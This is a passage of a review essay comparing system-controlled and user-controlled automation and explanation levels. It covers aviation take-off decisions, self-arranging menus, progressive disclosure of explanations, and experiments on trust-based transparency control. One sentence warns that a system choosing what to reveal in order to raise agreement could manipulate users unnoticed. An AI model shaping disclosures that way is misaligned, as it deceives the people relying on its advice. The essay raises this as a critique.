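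Thropp and colleagues conclude that the amount of control operators want may differ from the amount they need. Their comparison is also between separate experiments, though, and neither used a system that changed the level of automation during the task. Saghafian and colleagues cite the study in support of adaptive automation, but it better supports a well-chosen static level. Students who reported more difficulty controlling their attention tended to give the machine more to do, which seems sensible.

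People's errors in judging themselves also weaken some of the evidence for adaptive automation. Bailey's main finding was that students with the button *rated* their workload higher. If people judge their own workload poorly, researchers should be cautious about using those ratings to show that a system judges it better.

System control is better on these grounds only if the system estimates the operator's need for help more accurately than the operator does. It will sometimes do so when the operator is tired and has stopped noticing mistakes. But operators also have information that sensors don't pick up. A pilot who sees a storm ahead can hand over a task before the work gets harder, while a system that measures strain can respond only once the pilot is under strain.

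### When there is no time to ask

The other strong argument for system control concerns emergencies. In 1995, a Boeing 757 was about to hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, when a warning sounded. The pilots immediately applied full thrust to climb, but they had forgotten to retract the speed brake they had extended to descend. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control*, argues that a system that retracted the brake automatically could have prevented the crash. It is hard to imagine a pilot wanting both full thrust and the speed brake, so the system would have carried out the pilots' latest intention.

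Deciding who should have authority is harder when the right action is in doubt. If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating for take-off, the crew's choice to stop or continue depends on V1, a decision speed they have worked out beforehand. Below V1 they should normally stop, and above it they should continue, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. Near V1 they have almost no time to decide, and the warning may be false. Designers already protect pilots from some distractions at this point. In one arrangement Inagaki describes, the engine-fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or some 25 seconds have passed since V1.

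The pilot usually has full responsibility for the decision to stop or continue. Inagaki analysed it with a probability model and proved that it should neither be fully automated nor always be left to the pilot. Authority should instead pass between them according to the situation. A much simpler calculation than Inagaki's, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. It needs three probabilities:

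- w is the chance that the computer makes the wrong decision, for example because a sensor reports an engine failure that hasn't happened.
- j is the chance that a pilot who decides in time makes the wrong decision.
- h is the chance that the pilot hesitates until it is too late.

If every wrong or late decision is equally bad, the pilot's total chance of failure is

h + (1 − h)j

The pilot should have authority as long as this is lower than w, which is the same as

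h < (w − j) / (1 − j)

Suppose the computer is wrong 2 percent of the time and an unhurried pilot 0.5 percent of the time. The pilot should decide as long as the chance of hesitating too long is below about 1.5 percent. Early in the take-off, when there is plenty of time, that chance might be 0.1 percent, so the pilot's total risk is 0.6 percent. Just before V1, the chance of hesitating too long might be 10 percent, which raises the pilot's total risk to about 10.5 percent. The computer is then the better choice, even though its accuracy and the pilot's judgement have not changed.

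In reality, the mistakes aren't equally bad. Stopping unnecessarily at low speed may cause only a delay, whereas stopping too late can send the aircraft off the end of the runway. A fuller calculation would multiply the probability of each mistake by how much harm it would do, which could change when authority should shift. The result also depends on how good the pilot and the computer are. The computer should decide throughout if it made fewer mistakes than even an unhurried pilot, and the pilot should always decide if pilots never hesitated and were more accurate than the computer.

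A trigger based on speed would avoid one of the main objections to adaptive automation, because the crew can read the speed on their instruments and know in advance when the computer will take over. However, the calculation depends on how often pilots hesitate and how often computers make the wrong decision, which are difficult to estimate because engine failures close to V1 are rare. The calculation also does not support system control when there is plenty of time to ask the operator, as there usually is in a factory.

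Pilots might also reject the arrangement. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) write that machines need authority in time-critical situations to keep systems safe, but that it is not obvious whether people will accept this.

### Calhoun's case for operator control

Ten years after working on the Kidwell paper, Calhoun argued in a review, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, that human authority should come first. Berretta and colleagues connect this position with concerns about transparency, trust and accountability as machines act more independently. Calhoun also warned that people may reject adaptive automation or lose situation awareness, especially if its changes are unpredictable or seem unreasonable.

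Researchers have spent decades looking for the best trigger for adaptive automation, and Calhoun wants them to study adaptable automation with efficient interfaces instead. This is a good reply to Bailey's finding that a button adds to the workload. A button that gives ten seconds of help is not an efficient interface, and neither Bailey nor Berretta gave participants anything like a playbook.

Berretta's paper reverses the title of Calhoun's, and its findings count against a general preference for operator control. The adaptive robot was faster than the adaptable one, and participants became significantly more absorbed in their work with it than with the static robot. Berretta and colleagues suggest that having to judge whether the speed is still right interrupts that absorption. They had also expected operator control to give people a greater sense of autonomy. Participants with the buttons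 reported significantly more autonomy than those with the static robot, but about as much as those with the adaptive robot. The researchers think this may be because people could control the adaptive robot indirectly, by moving.

Still, these results don't address much of Calhoun's case. Assembling a gearbox is repetitive, undemanding work, and changing the robot's speed didn't take any decision away from the participants. The experiment can't show who would be accountable if a system made a dangerous choice, or whether an operator would understand that choice well enough to correct it. Participants felt slightly less safe with the adaptive robot, though the difference was not significant.

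Berretta and colleagues therefore lean towards system control only for highly structured, repetitive work, and suggest that operator control may be better where the risks or demands are high. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it conflicts with the argument that high risk in an emergency is a reason to let the system act. The time available may be a better guide than the level of risk. An operator has time to use knowledge that the system lacks if a high-risk decision can wait a minute, but not if it must be made within a second.

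### A meta-analysis that includes both kinds

*Teaming with Technology*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Jessica Johnson, pools 35 studies that compared what Johnson calls adaptive automation with static automation or manual control. It measures each effect in standard deviations to combine results from different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval |
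|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

Johnson counted a study as "adaptive" if either the system *or the user* changed the level, so these averages combine adaptive and adaptable automation. They suggest that automation that can change during use is better than automation that can't, or than no automation, but they don't show whether the system or the user should change it.

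Johnson recorded who had authority in each study but gives no separate averages for system control and operator control. The paper also doesn't list the 35 studies, so other researchers can't easily calculate those averages themselves.

In the meta-analysis, triggers based on the operator's state produced the largest gains, followed by those based on events. Performance triggers produced the smallest and least consistent gains, which fits the anxiety and fatigue in the experiments by Sauer and colleagues. Johnson gives no figures for this ranking either, so it is more useful as a reason to test triggers against each other than as a guide to choosing one.

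### Systems that propose a change and wait

If people often don't notice that they need help but lose track of changes they didn't make, a natural compromise is for the system to suggest changes and the operator to make them. Saghafian and colleagues report that Sauer's group proposed a similar form of adaptable automation, which would use performance or physiological measures to tell operators that more help was available.

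Montgomery tested such a hybrid in a second experiment, with 18 students and the same fictional plant. A tone signalled when to turn the automation on or off, but it switched only when the student pressed the key. If the student ignored the tone and performance stayed beyond the limit, the label showing the current mode turned from white to blue, then green, yellow and red.

The results with prompts mostly fell between those for the other two arrangements. Students with sole control reset 86 percent of the high gauges, compared with 89.5 percent for those who received prompts and 95 percent when the computer turned on the automation by itself. Prompts roughly doubled the time that students spent with the automation on, from 20 screen updates to 39, but that time rose to 63 when the computer had control. The students evidently ignored some of the computer's suggestions or delayed acting on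 them.

Prompts may also have helped students keep track of the mode. In the first experiment, students made more mode errors when the computer switched the automation both on and off than when the computer only switched it on. In the second, students prompted for both changes made about as many errors as those for whom the computer only switched the automation on. Montgomery suggests that pressing the key themselves kept them aware of what had changed. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between two experiments, because the second had no condition in which the computer made both changes. Students with sole control still made the fewest errors.

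The rule for sending a prompt or switching the automation on also mattered. One version acted as soon as performance crossed a limit. Another waited until performance had stayed beyond the limit for two screen updates in a row, so that brief lapses didn't trigger a change. With the version that waited, students used the automation less and scored more points, an average of 1,577 compared with 1,377, while the share of high gauges they reset fell by less than two percentage points. The difference in points was no longer significant after Montgomery corrected for the scoring.

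Operators who receive a prompt don't have to notice that they are overloaded, but they still have to hear the prompt, judge it and respond. When students had unlimited time, those who received prompts took longer to click on the red bars as the reservoirs became harder to control, while those for whom the computer switched the automation on did not. So prompts may burden operators most when they are busiest, as Parasuraman and colleagues had warned about asking for consent.

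A designer also has to decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer. In Montgomery's plant, the label turned red and the student kept the task, which was harmless because the worst outcome was a lost point or an emergency reset. During a take-off, if a pilot hasn't answered by V1, that hesitation may be why the computer is the safer choice, and waiting for consent would defeat the purpose of the system. The system could instead allow a short time for a veto, or take over at a speed the crew agreed to before the take-off run.

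## From control of tasks to control of information: menus, progressive disclosure and system-set transparency

An adaptive system can leave everyone's tasks alone and change only what the user sees, as the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did when it swapped display pages. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, counted this as a kind of adaptation in its own right. Earlier classifications had concentrated on dividing tasks between people and machines. Theirs has four categories:

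- **Who does a task.** A collision-avoidance system takes over the flying when another aircraft is too close for the pilot to react in time.
- **When a task happens.** A phone silences its ringtone because the calendar shows a meeting.
- **How people and machines exchange information.** A communications system stops pushing messages to a busy soldier and holds them until the soldier asks.
- **What information appears.** A car's map shows more detail in slow city traffic than on a fast rural road.

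Changes in the last category can affect the quantity, level of abstraction or quality of information. For example, a system might hide minor symbols, combine several readings into one warning, or send a few still images because full video would arrive too late. This category also includes transparency, when the information is about the system's own aims and reasons.

Feigh and colleagues apply the same four categories whether the system or the operator starts the change. The car's map could zoom out by itself at high speed, or only when the driver presses a button. Their one condition for any change of content is that users must still get the information they need for their work. A system can meet that condition only if it can determine what the user needs. For example, a driver looking for a side road on a fast rural route needs the detail that the map drops when it zooms out.

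### Menus that rearrange themselves

Ordinary office software gave researchers an easy way to compare system control with user control of a display. In Microsoft Office 2000, each menu first opened with only some of its commands. The software added a command to this short menu once the user had chosen it, and removed it after a period of disuse. Users could turn the feature off or reset it, but they couldn't see or edit the software's record of their habits.

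Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, tested 27 students on "split" menus, which put four items above a dividing line for quick access. The students made 200 selections from three menus, took a short break, and then made the same 200 again. The sequences came from an administrative assistant's real use of Microsoft Word, with the commands disguised as cities, drinks and so on. Each student tried three versions:

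- In the static version, the top four items were the ones that the coming sequence used most.
- The adaptive version started with the same four, then kept two frequently used and two recently used items at the top.
- The adaptable version started with nothing at the top. During the break, students could move items there by clicking on arrows.

| | Static | Adaptable | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
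| Second 200 selections, all 27 students | 307 seconds | 319 seconds | 332 seconds |
| Second 200 selections, the 22 who customised properly | 302 seconds | 301 seconds | 327 seconds |
| Students who preferred it overall | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Students who found it the most frustrating | 10 | 1 | 15 |

The static menu was significantly faster than the adaptive one whichever version students tried first. For students who had already used another version, the adaptable menu was about as fast as the static menu and faster than the adaptive one. But for students who started with it, the adaptable menu was slower than the static menu and no faster than the adaptive one. Four of the five students who failed to customise properly were in that group. They apparently hadn't yet seen how much a good set of top items could help, so Findlater and McGrenere recommend showing users examples as well as making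 customisation easy.

The times seem to favour user control, but they leave out customising, which took an average of 142 seconds. Students who customised then saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu. At that rate, they would need nearly 1,100 selections to make up the time spent customising. Findlater and McGrenere equate 200 selections with roughly four weeks of the assistant's work, so this would take about five months. Customising is worthwhile for someone who uses the same program for years, but not for someone whose needs change every few weeks.

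The comparison also favored the static menu. The experimenters knew every selection in advance and gave the static menu the best four items for the whole sequence, which a designer could rarely do. The adaptive menu started with those same four items, so its changes could help only by matching short-term patterns in the selections.

The students' preferences were clearer than their times. Significantly more students preferred the adaptable menu to the static one, though its lead over the adaptive menu was not significant. Sixteen students thought they were most efficient with the adaptable menu, but many of them were not. In an earlier field study by McGrenere and colleagues, most people using Word for real work also preferred a version they customised themselves (65 percent, against 15 percent for Microsoft's adaptive menus). Because some students still strongly supported the adaptive menu,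 Findlater and McGrenere suggest a mixed design in which the system proposes additions and deletions.

### Is it worse to be unpredictable or wrong?

Six students in the menu experiment complained that the adaptive menu was inconsistent. An adaptive menu can slow people down because they don't know where an item will be, or because the system has put the wrong items at the top. Findlater and McGrenere tried to make their rule for arranging the menu as predictable as possible, but their experiment couldn't separate these two problems.

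Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied predictability and accuracy separately in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. Their 23 participants had to find and click 60 buttons, one after another, in a modified version of Word. The buttons were in pop-up menus, but an extra toolbar showed copies of eight of them and changed as the participant worked. The toolbar showed the eight most recently used buttons in the predictable conditions and changed at random in the unpredictable ones. The experimenters arranged the sequences so that the toolbar contained the right button either 50 or 70 percent of the time.

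| | Random, 50% accurate | Predictable, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Predictable, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 196 seconds | 199 seconds | 176 seconds | 177 seconds |
| Use of the toolbar when it had the right button | 69% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| "In control", 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 4.41 | 4.27 | 5.05 |
| "Frustrating", 1 to 7 | 4.23 | 3.50 | 2.55 | 2.73 |

Greater accuracy made people faster, less frustrated and more likely to use the toolbar. Predictability had no significant effect on speed or use, although eleven participants commented after a random condition that the toolbar seemed random, confusing or otherwise unpredictable. Both accuracy and predictability made people feel more in control.

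The adaptive menu's slowness is weak evidence against system control in general, because a system with more accurate predictions might have done much better. Similarly, automatic switching in Montgomery's plant experiment helped more when the trigger took account of the gauges. But greater accuracy may not remove the students' dislike of the adaptive menu. Predictability gave Gajos's participants a sense of control unrelated to how fast they worked, and an adaptable menu is predictable by design.

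The two experiments also differed in what happened when the system guessed wrong. Gajos's toolbar held copies of buttons and left the originals in place, so a participant who didn't find the right button there lost only the time spent looking. Findlater and McGrenere's adaptive menu moved the items themselves, so someone who had learned an item's position could look for it in the wrong place. Unpredictability may therefore do more harm when a system rearranges a display than when it adds to one that stays the same. Gajos and colleagues also had no condition in which users chose the buttons, so their results can't show whether accurate system control beats user control.

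People notice when they can't find a command in a menu, but they may not notice a missing explanation or warning. The menu studies are therefore better evidence about the effort of using a changing display than about the danger of relying on an incomplete one.

### Progressive disclosure

Progressive disclosure gives the user control over information without asking for decisions at the start. The system shows little at first, and the user opens more detail step by step. Designers of the Xerox Star, an early office computer, and of early word processors used it to hide advanced controls from beginners. According to UX Tigers, a website on interface design, a 1984 result showed that novices learned faster and made fewer errors this way.

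Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, applied the idea to explanations after an experiment that didn't go as they expected. They built the E-meter, a web page that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. Its model gives each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and updates a gauge whenever the user types one. It learned the weights from 6,249 short entries by 164 people who had also rated their own moods. Its predictions were off by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Emotion suited the experiment because people know how they feel and can judge the system's answer.

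The E-meter came in two versions that used the same model. One showed only the gauge. The other also coloured each word according to its weight, so users could see which words were moving the gauge.

Before trying either version, participants watched animations of both and predicted how accurate each would be. They expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average compared with 4.24 for the gauge alone. They then used each version to write about an emotional experience from the previous week. Of the 74 participants in the analysis, half said they would rather use the coloured words again and half preferred the gauge alone. They didn't trust one version significantly more than the other.

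People who preferred the coloured words often said they could see how the system worked. Those who preferred the gauge gave two main reasons. Thirteen found the colours distracting, although the workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. One of them wouldn't have minded the colours as much if they could be turned on and off. Others noticed mistakes the gauge would have hidden. One participant had used the word "isolated" for the most negative thought in the text, and couldn't overlook that the system had marked the word as unimportant.

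The most worrying reason, given by nearly a quarter of those who preferred the gauge, was that this version considered the whole text instead of judging individual words. Neither version considered the whole text, but seeing less had led these people to think the gauge version did.

In a companion paper, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) report that transparency made the system seem more accurate to some participants and less accurate to others. Their 2020 journal article, which covers four studies, offers an explanation. They found that transparency can help people work out how an algorithm operates, but can also lower their opinion of its accuracy by exposing its errors. People were more likely to consult the explanation, and learned more from it, while they were still forming an idea of how the system worked. This supports giving explanations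 on request, because people's interest in them varies over time. But someone who has settled on a wrong idea may have stopped consulting them.

Springer and Whittaker then interviewed 12 students as they used the E-meter. Six saw the coloured words as they typed, and the other six saw them only after they finished writing and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students wanted to see only the most emotional words. Some objected to word ratings that were correct. For example, the model gave "I" a slightly negative weight, which agrees with research linking frequent use of the word to low mood, but students thought it should be neutral.

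Other students assumed that the gauge showed the ratio of positive to negative words, and were confused when a text with mostly green words got a negative rating. One of them looked more closely and realised that a single strong word, such as "upset", could outweigh several mild ones. So a detailed explanation can correct a wrong idea, but only if the user works through it.

Another student pressed the button, saw the coloured words and immediately wanted to press it again for a list of reasons why the system worked as it did. This suggested a staged design to Springer and Whittaker:

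1. The user sees only the overall rating.
2. The first press opens a sentence explaining that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words.
3. The second press reveals the few words that influenced the rating most.
4. The third press reveals the other words that contributed.
5. Further presses could explain the model or how its developers collected the data.

They sketch a similar sequence for a program that predicts a patient's risk of disease. It would start with a risk score and a short explanation, then show the main factors, then similar patients and their outcomes. Someone still interested could edit the patient's details and see how the predicted risk changed.

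Springer and Whittaker proposed these designs based on their interviews and had not yet compared them with simpler displays. They also suggest that users may benefit from simple initial feedback that hides possible errors, which is risky advice outside a low-stakes system like the E-meter. A soldier who sees only a confident recommendation could make the same mistake as the participants who thought the gauge understood the whole text. In a system where errors matter, the first layer should at least show how uncertain the answer is.

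*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) gives more direct evidence on staged explanations. It compared summaries with detailed explanations of the data used to train an AI system, and showing everything at once with progressive disclosure. People who opened detailed explanations step by step took in significantly more than others did, while reporting about as much mental effort as people who had only summaries. People shown all the detail at once didn't consistently critique the system better than those with summaries.

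Participants found summaries more comfortable, but this comfort didn't help them evaluate the system better. This is a problem when users choose how much explanation to see, since they may stop at the first layer because it is easy to read, even if they need the second.

### Which explanations do people ask for?

A staged design also has to put the right information behind the first button. In *Assessing demand for intelligibility in context-aware applications*, Lim and Dey (2009) studied software that acts on what it senses about a user's situation. They asked people what they would want to know about four applications described in scenarios. In a second experiment, they offered people particular kinds of information, such as why the application had acted, why it hadn't done something else and how certain it was, and asked whether these would satisfy them. People wanted different information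 in different circumstances, so a single standard explanation would often leave out what they wanted to know.

This supports letting users choose the kind of explanation as well as the amount. If a soldier expected heavy armour and the system recommended light armour, the soldier's question is "why not heavy armour?", and a longer explanation of why the system chose light armour may not answer it.

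Scenarios are limited because people have to guess what they would want. Springer and Whittaker's participants wrongly predicted how much better they would find the coloured words. Springer and Whittaker also describe a later experiment by Lim and Dey in which explanations made people question a hypothetical system more and agree with it less. They add that the effect may be the opposite for highly certain systems. Less agreement is a problem only if the system was right, so people's preferences can't determine which explanations they need.

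### A system that chooses how much to show

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that sets the transparency level for the user, based on estimates of the user's trust and workload. Participants in the online experiments searched 15 buildings per mission for gunmen, with advice from a simulated robot. Before each search, they chose heavy or light armour. A search in heavy armour took 7 seconds and was always safe. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, but meeting gunmen added a 20-second recovery.

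The robot recommended one kind of armour and was right 70 percent of the time. Its report had three possible levels of transparency:

- Low transparency gave the recommendation and whether the robot had detected gunmen.
- Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had detected.
- High transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could examine for themselves.

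The only information the controller has about the person is whether they followed the last recommendation and how long they took to decide. It treats agreement as a sign of trust and a slow decision as a sign of high workload. It also takes into account which armour the robot is recommending and whether the robot's last recommendation was right. It can change only the transparency level, not the recommendation or the choice of armour.

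Akash and colleagues first gathered data from 196 people who used each transparency level for a whole mission. In most situations, high transparency was most likely to move people from high trust to low trust. That was often useful, because the robot was wrong nearly a third of the time. People who already seemed overloaded were more likely to recover with medium transparency than with low, perhaps because a bare recommendation left them unsure what to do. A system that automatically cuts explanations when the user is busy could therefore increase the user's workload.

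The researchers then tested three versions of the controller on 197 other people. The versions differed in how much weight they gave to correct decisions relative to quick ones. The version that weighted both equally never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to examine. The other two showed the images when the person seemed to trust the robot very strongly, to encourage a more careful decision.

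Among the fixed levels, high transparency led to the best decisions, and low and medium transparency led to quicker ones. All three versions of the controller fell between fixed high and fixed low transparency on both measures. One version led to better decisions than fixed medium transparency but slower responses. The controller did not beat the fixed levels on both accuracy and speed at once, but it provided a way to adjust the balance between them.

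The experiment had no group that saw the same mixture of levels regardless of their own behaviour, so it can't show that sensing the person was worthwhile. Some or all of the result might come simply from showing the images some of the time. NASA included a comparison with such a group when it tested brain-wave switching in 2001. The experiment also had no group that could open the images on request, so it doesn't compare system-set with user-chosen transparency.

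The task itself favoured high transparency. Gunmen were present in half of the buildings, so a recommendation of light armour was wrong 30 percent of the time. The average cost of following it was

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds

Heavy armour always added 7 seconds. A participant who ignored the robot and always wore heavy armour would therefore have done better, on average, than one who followed every recommendation. The participants didn't know how often the robot failed. Extra information was especially valuable here because it was the main way to tell good recommendations of light armour from bad ones. With a more reliable robot, examining images might not have been worth the time.

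The estimates of trust and workload also rest on weak evidence. In the researchers' model, a person in the high-trust state agrees with the robot about 98 percent of the time, and a person in the low-trust state almost never does, so the estimate of trust is close to a record of whether the person agreed last time. But someone who examined all seven images and found the robot was right would also agree. Similarly, a long pause might mean the person is overloaded or reading carefully.

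The controller's purpose is also a concern. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the controller always tried to raise trust, because wrongly following that advice added only four seconds. This was reasonable in the experiment, but a system that chooses what to reveal based on how it will affect agreement could also keep people agreeing when they shouldn't, and they couldn't easily notice. Letting users choose how much the system reveals gives some protection, as long as it answers them truthfully.

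### Agreeing in advance what to report

Both progressive disclosure and Akash's controller deal with what to show once the machine has an answer. Miller, whose delegation interfaces let operators call plays, argued in *Delegation and transparency* that much of this can be settled earlier. If people have agreed on a task with the automation in advance, that agreement guides what the automation should report and makes the reports easier to understand.

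If a drone sent to photograph a bridge suddenly turns west, an operator who knows nothing about its plan needs to learn its aim, why it turned and what will happen next, but an operator who ordered it to pass west of a gun position needs none of this. For the second operator, the drone can fly the agreed route without comment and report only departures from the agreement, such as a delay to the photograph caused by a headwind.

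Delegation lets users choose the level of transparency before the work gets busy. According to Feigh and colleagues, Miller and Parasuraman saw it as a strength of delegation that the supervisor can decide how much monitoring, approving and reviewing a task requires. An operator could ask for confirmation at every waypoint on a dangerous flight and only a final report on a routine one. Choosing in advance partly answers the objection that overloaded people have no time to ask for explanations.

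The more detailed the agreement, the less the system has to explain later. An operator who orders the flight with the two-choice command may still wonder why the drone has turned west, while one who specifies every waypoint has few questions. Delegation therefore moves some of the work of understanding the machine from the flight to the planning stage, when there is usually more time.

An agreement may also leave out things worth reporting, such as fog closing in on the bridge. Johnson and colleagues' table of mutual needs would help a designer find such cases, but the system still needs a rule for reporting events that neither the designer nor the operator foresaw. Miller supports the argument with examples from delegation systems, but these don't show how much reporting people can safely do without.

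### Do the old objections apply to displays?

Unpredictability, oscillation and mode confusion can all arise when only the display changes, but they don't cause the same harm as when tasks shift between the person and the system.

Unpredictable changes usually do less harm when they affect information rather than tasks. Someone who is unexpectedly handed back a task has to start doing it at once, but a user can ignore an extra toolbar that changes unexpectedly. Gajos's participants worked just as fast with the random toolbar as with the predictable one, and the helicopter pilots who tested the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate also tolerated automatic changes to their screens. Changes are more disruptive if the display moves something that people have learned to find in one place, or removes something they were reading.

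Explanations that appear unpredictably also create an ambiguity that toolbars don't. Suppose a system sometimes shows a warning about poor sensor data and sometimes omits it to reduce the user's workload. A user who sees no warning can't tell whether the data are good or the system left the warning out. If the user has to check every time, omitting the warning saves them very little work.

A display can oscillate whenever it affects the measurement that controls it. Suppose a system hides its reasons when the user's decisions slow down and shows them when decisions speed up. Reading the reasons takes time, so decisions slow down and the system hides the reasons. Decisions then speed up and the reasons come back. As with workload-triggered aid, the remedy is a wide enough gap between the thresholds for hiding and showing the reasons.

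Akash and colleagues report that their controller sometimes changed the transparency level rapidly between buildings. This may not have been that kind of oscillation, since the controller also responded to the robot's recommendation and last result, which varied between buildings. The controller's model was based on data from people who saw only one level throughout a mission, and Akash and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for how rapid changes affect trust and workload. Progressive disclosure avoids this problem because details open or close only when the user acts.

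Mode confusion changes more than the other two, because a system that changes only the display doesn't change who does which task, so it can't hand back a task without the user noticing. But people can still misread the display. A driver who doesn't notice that the map has zoomed out may think a turning is 200 metres away when it is a kilometre away.

People can also draw false conclusions about a system from how much it shows. The participants who thought that the E-meter's gauge understood their whole text were wrong about how the system worked, though only the display had changed. If a system switched between two such displays by itself, users might reasonably think that its abilities had changed too.

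User control doesn't remove this risk, since people can forget that they closed a panel or never discover it. A visible button at least reminds them that there is more to see. When a system omits something automatically, its designer has to add a reminder, for instance a label showing the current level of detail and a way to open the rest.

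## Does letting users choose the transparency level help?

If users decide how much a system explains, they can skip the detail when a decision is easy and study it when a decision is hard. This should save time without making their decisions worse. It might even improve their decisions, because people probably read an explanation more carefully if they asked for it. Researchers have tested these ideas in only a few experiments, which compared user choice with different alternatives.

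### Asking for information or stepping through it

*Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) compared giving users information on request with presenting it in a fixed sequence. Participants used uncrewed vehicles to monitor sites on land and at sea. For each decision, a software agent proposed two plans, and the participant chose the better one or rejected both. The agent could show the facts it was using, what it inferred from them (for instance, that bad weather might ground an aircraft), and what it predicted would happen. Participants could open any of this information in any order when it was available on request, but had to step through all of it in the fixed sequence.

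Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, report that people who could ask for information chose high transparency on 68 percent of trials. They decided faster than people with the fixed sequence, trusted the agent more and were about as accurate. In an early account of the work, in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, 36 students took about 15 percent less time with information on request than with the fixed sequence, and their average trust rating was 4.04 compared with 3.66. They made the right decision 55 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the fixed sequence, a difference that was not significant. Guessing would have been right 33 percent of the time.

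The time saving is not surprising, since people who can skip pages will usually finish sooner. Skipping them did no measurable harm to accuracy, which is more informative, although an experiment with 36 people could easily miss a moderate loss. The early account also says that information on request reduced workload, but the only sign of this in its results is the shorter time. The higher trust is hard to count as a benefit, because participants weren't significantly better at judging the plans.

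The fixed sequence was also a weak baseline. A display that shows everything at once lets people skip information by not looking at it, so researchers need to compare user choice with that kind of display to find out whether choice itself helps.

### Choosing a vehicle with imperfect advice

Tatasciore and colleagues made that comparison in two experiments. On each mission, a participant chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The better vehicle depended on how soon it would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. The weights of these factors changed between missions. When they were 80, 10 and 10 percent, the participant could consider only the most important factor, but weights of 40, 40 and 20 percent made the decision harder. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could also raise or lower a vehicle's scores.

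An automated aid called the Recommender labelled one vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. Plan A was the better choice on 80 percent of missions. The participants knew that the aid was "highly reliable" but not perfect. It came with two levels of transparency:

- Low transparency showed how much weight the aid gave to time, detectability and fuel.
- High transparency also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each of the three, with bar graphs of how it had worked out the scores.

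When the aid gave bad advice, it had left out something on the route or miscalculated its effect. High transparency made these mistakes visible. For example, if there was rain on the map but no rain symbol on the graph, the aid had not accounted for the rain. Some correct recommendations contained similar but harmless mistakes, so participants couldn't just reject the advice whenever they spotted one.

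In the first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions. On 100 missions, the computer set the transparency level, low for half and high for the other half, in random order. On the other 50, students chose the level themselves. They had six seconds to look over each mission, then rated its difficulty and picked low or high transparency before seeing the advice. A label marked each mission as low or high risk, and a wrong decision on a high-risk mission cost more of a cash bonus.

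Students chose high transparency on 39 percent of missions. On average, they rated the difficulty of these missions 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for those where they chose low transparency. They chose high transparency on 40 percent of high-risk missions and 37 percent of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference.

| First experiment | Fixed low | Fixed high | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
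| Hit rate (correct advice accepted) | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Bias (negative means leaning toward agreement) | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.42 |

Students had significantly higher hit rates when transparency was fixed at high or when they chose the level than when it was fixed at low. The correct rejection rate, the share of wrong advice that students refused, did not differ significantly. It was very roughly 70 percent in every condition, estimated from the hit rates and bias scores. Letting students choose did no better than fixed high transparency on any measure, and they rated their workload higher in the block where they chose.

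These effects are small. The aid was right on 40 of every 50 missions, so raising the hit rate from 88 to 92 percent adds fewer than two correct decisions. Students made about 42 to 44 correct decisions per 50, compared with the 40 they would have made by accepting all of the aid's advice.

For the second experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues changed the task to resemble their earlier studies, in which high transparency had helped. They removed the preview and the risk labels and gave 88 new participants a separate block of 50 missions for each condition. In the user-choice condition, the display started at low transparency and participants could press a button to increase it at any time.

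They pressed it on 43 percent of missions. Hit rates were again higher with fixed high transparency or choice than with fixed low transparency, and correct rejection rates again did not differ. The hit rate was slightly higher with fixed high transparency than with choice, but the difference just missed significance (p = 0.053). Fixed high transparency also led to faster decisions than fixed low transparency, but choice did not. The one clear result in favour of choice was that participants trusted the aid more than they did with fixed low transparency.

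### More agreement, but no better at catching errors

Neither experiment found a significant overall effect of fixed high transparency on d′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad. This could mean that there was little benefit for user choice to improve on. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore pooled the two experiments with four earlier ones that used the same or a very similar task. On average, fixed high transparency led to:

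- higher hit rates and a higher d′,
- faster correct decisions,
- lower workload, and higher trust and usability ratings,
- a stronger bias toward agreeing with the aid,
- no improvement in correct rejection rates.

The pooled analysis compares only the two fixed levels, so it supports showing more information but doesn't test whether letting users choose the level helps. The extra information mainly helped people accept good advice. It did not make them better at catching the system's mistakes, which is often why people want explanations.

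The bias toward agreeing may sound like a fault, but some bias is sensible when the advice is usually right. For someone who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible, standard signal detection theory gives the ideal bias as

ln(0.2 / 0.8) / d′

where 0.2 and 0.8 are how often the aid is wrong and right. The results of the first experiment imply a d′ of around 1.9, so the ideal bias is about −0.7. Even with high transparency, students leaned toward agreement less than that. By this standard they were too reluctant to accept the advice, which would explain why a display that made them more willing to accept it also made them slightly more accurate. The calculation would change if accepting wrong advice did much more harm than rejecting good advice, as it might with weapons.

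### Why didn't choice help?

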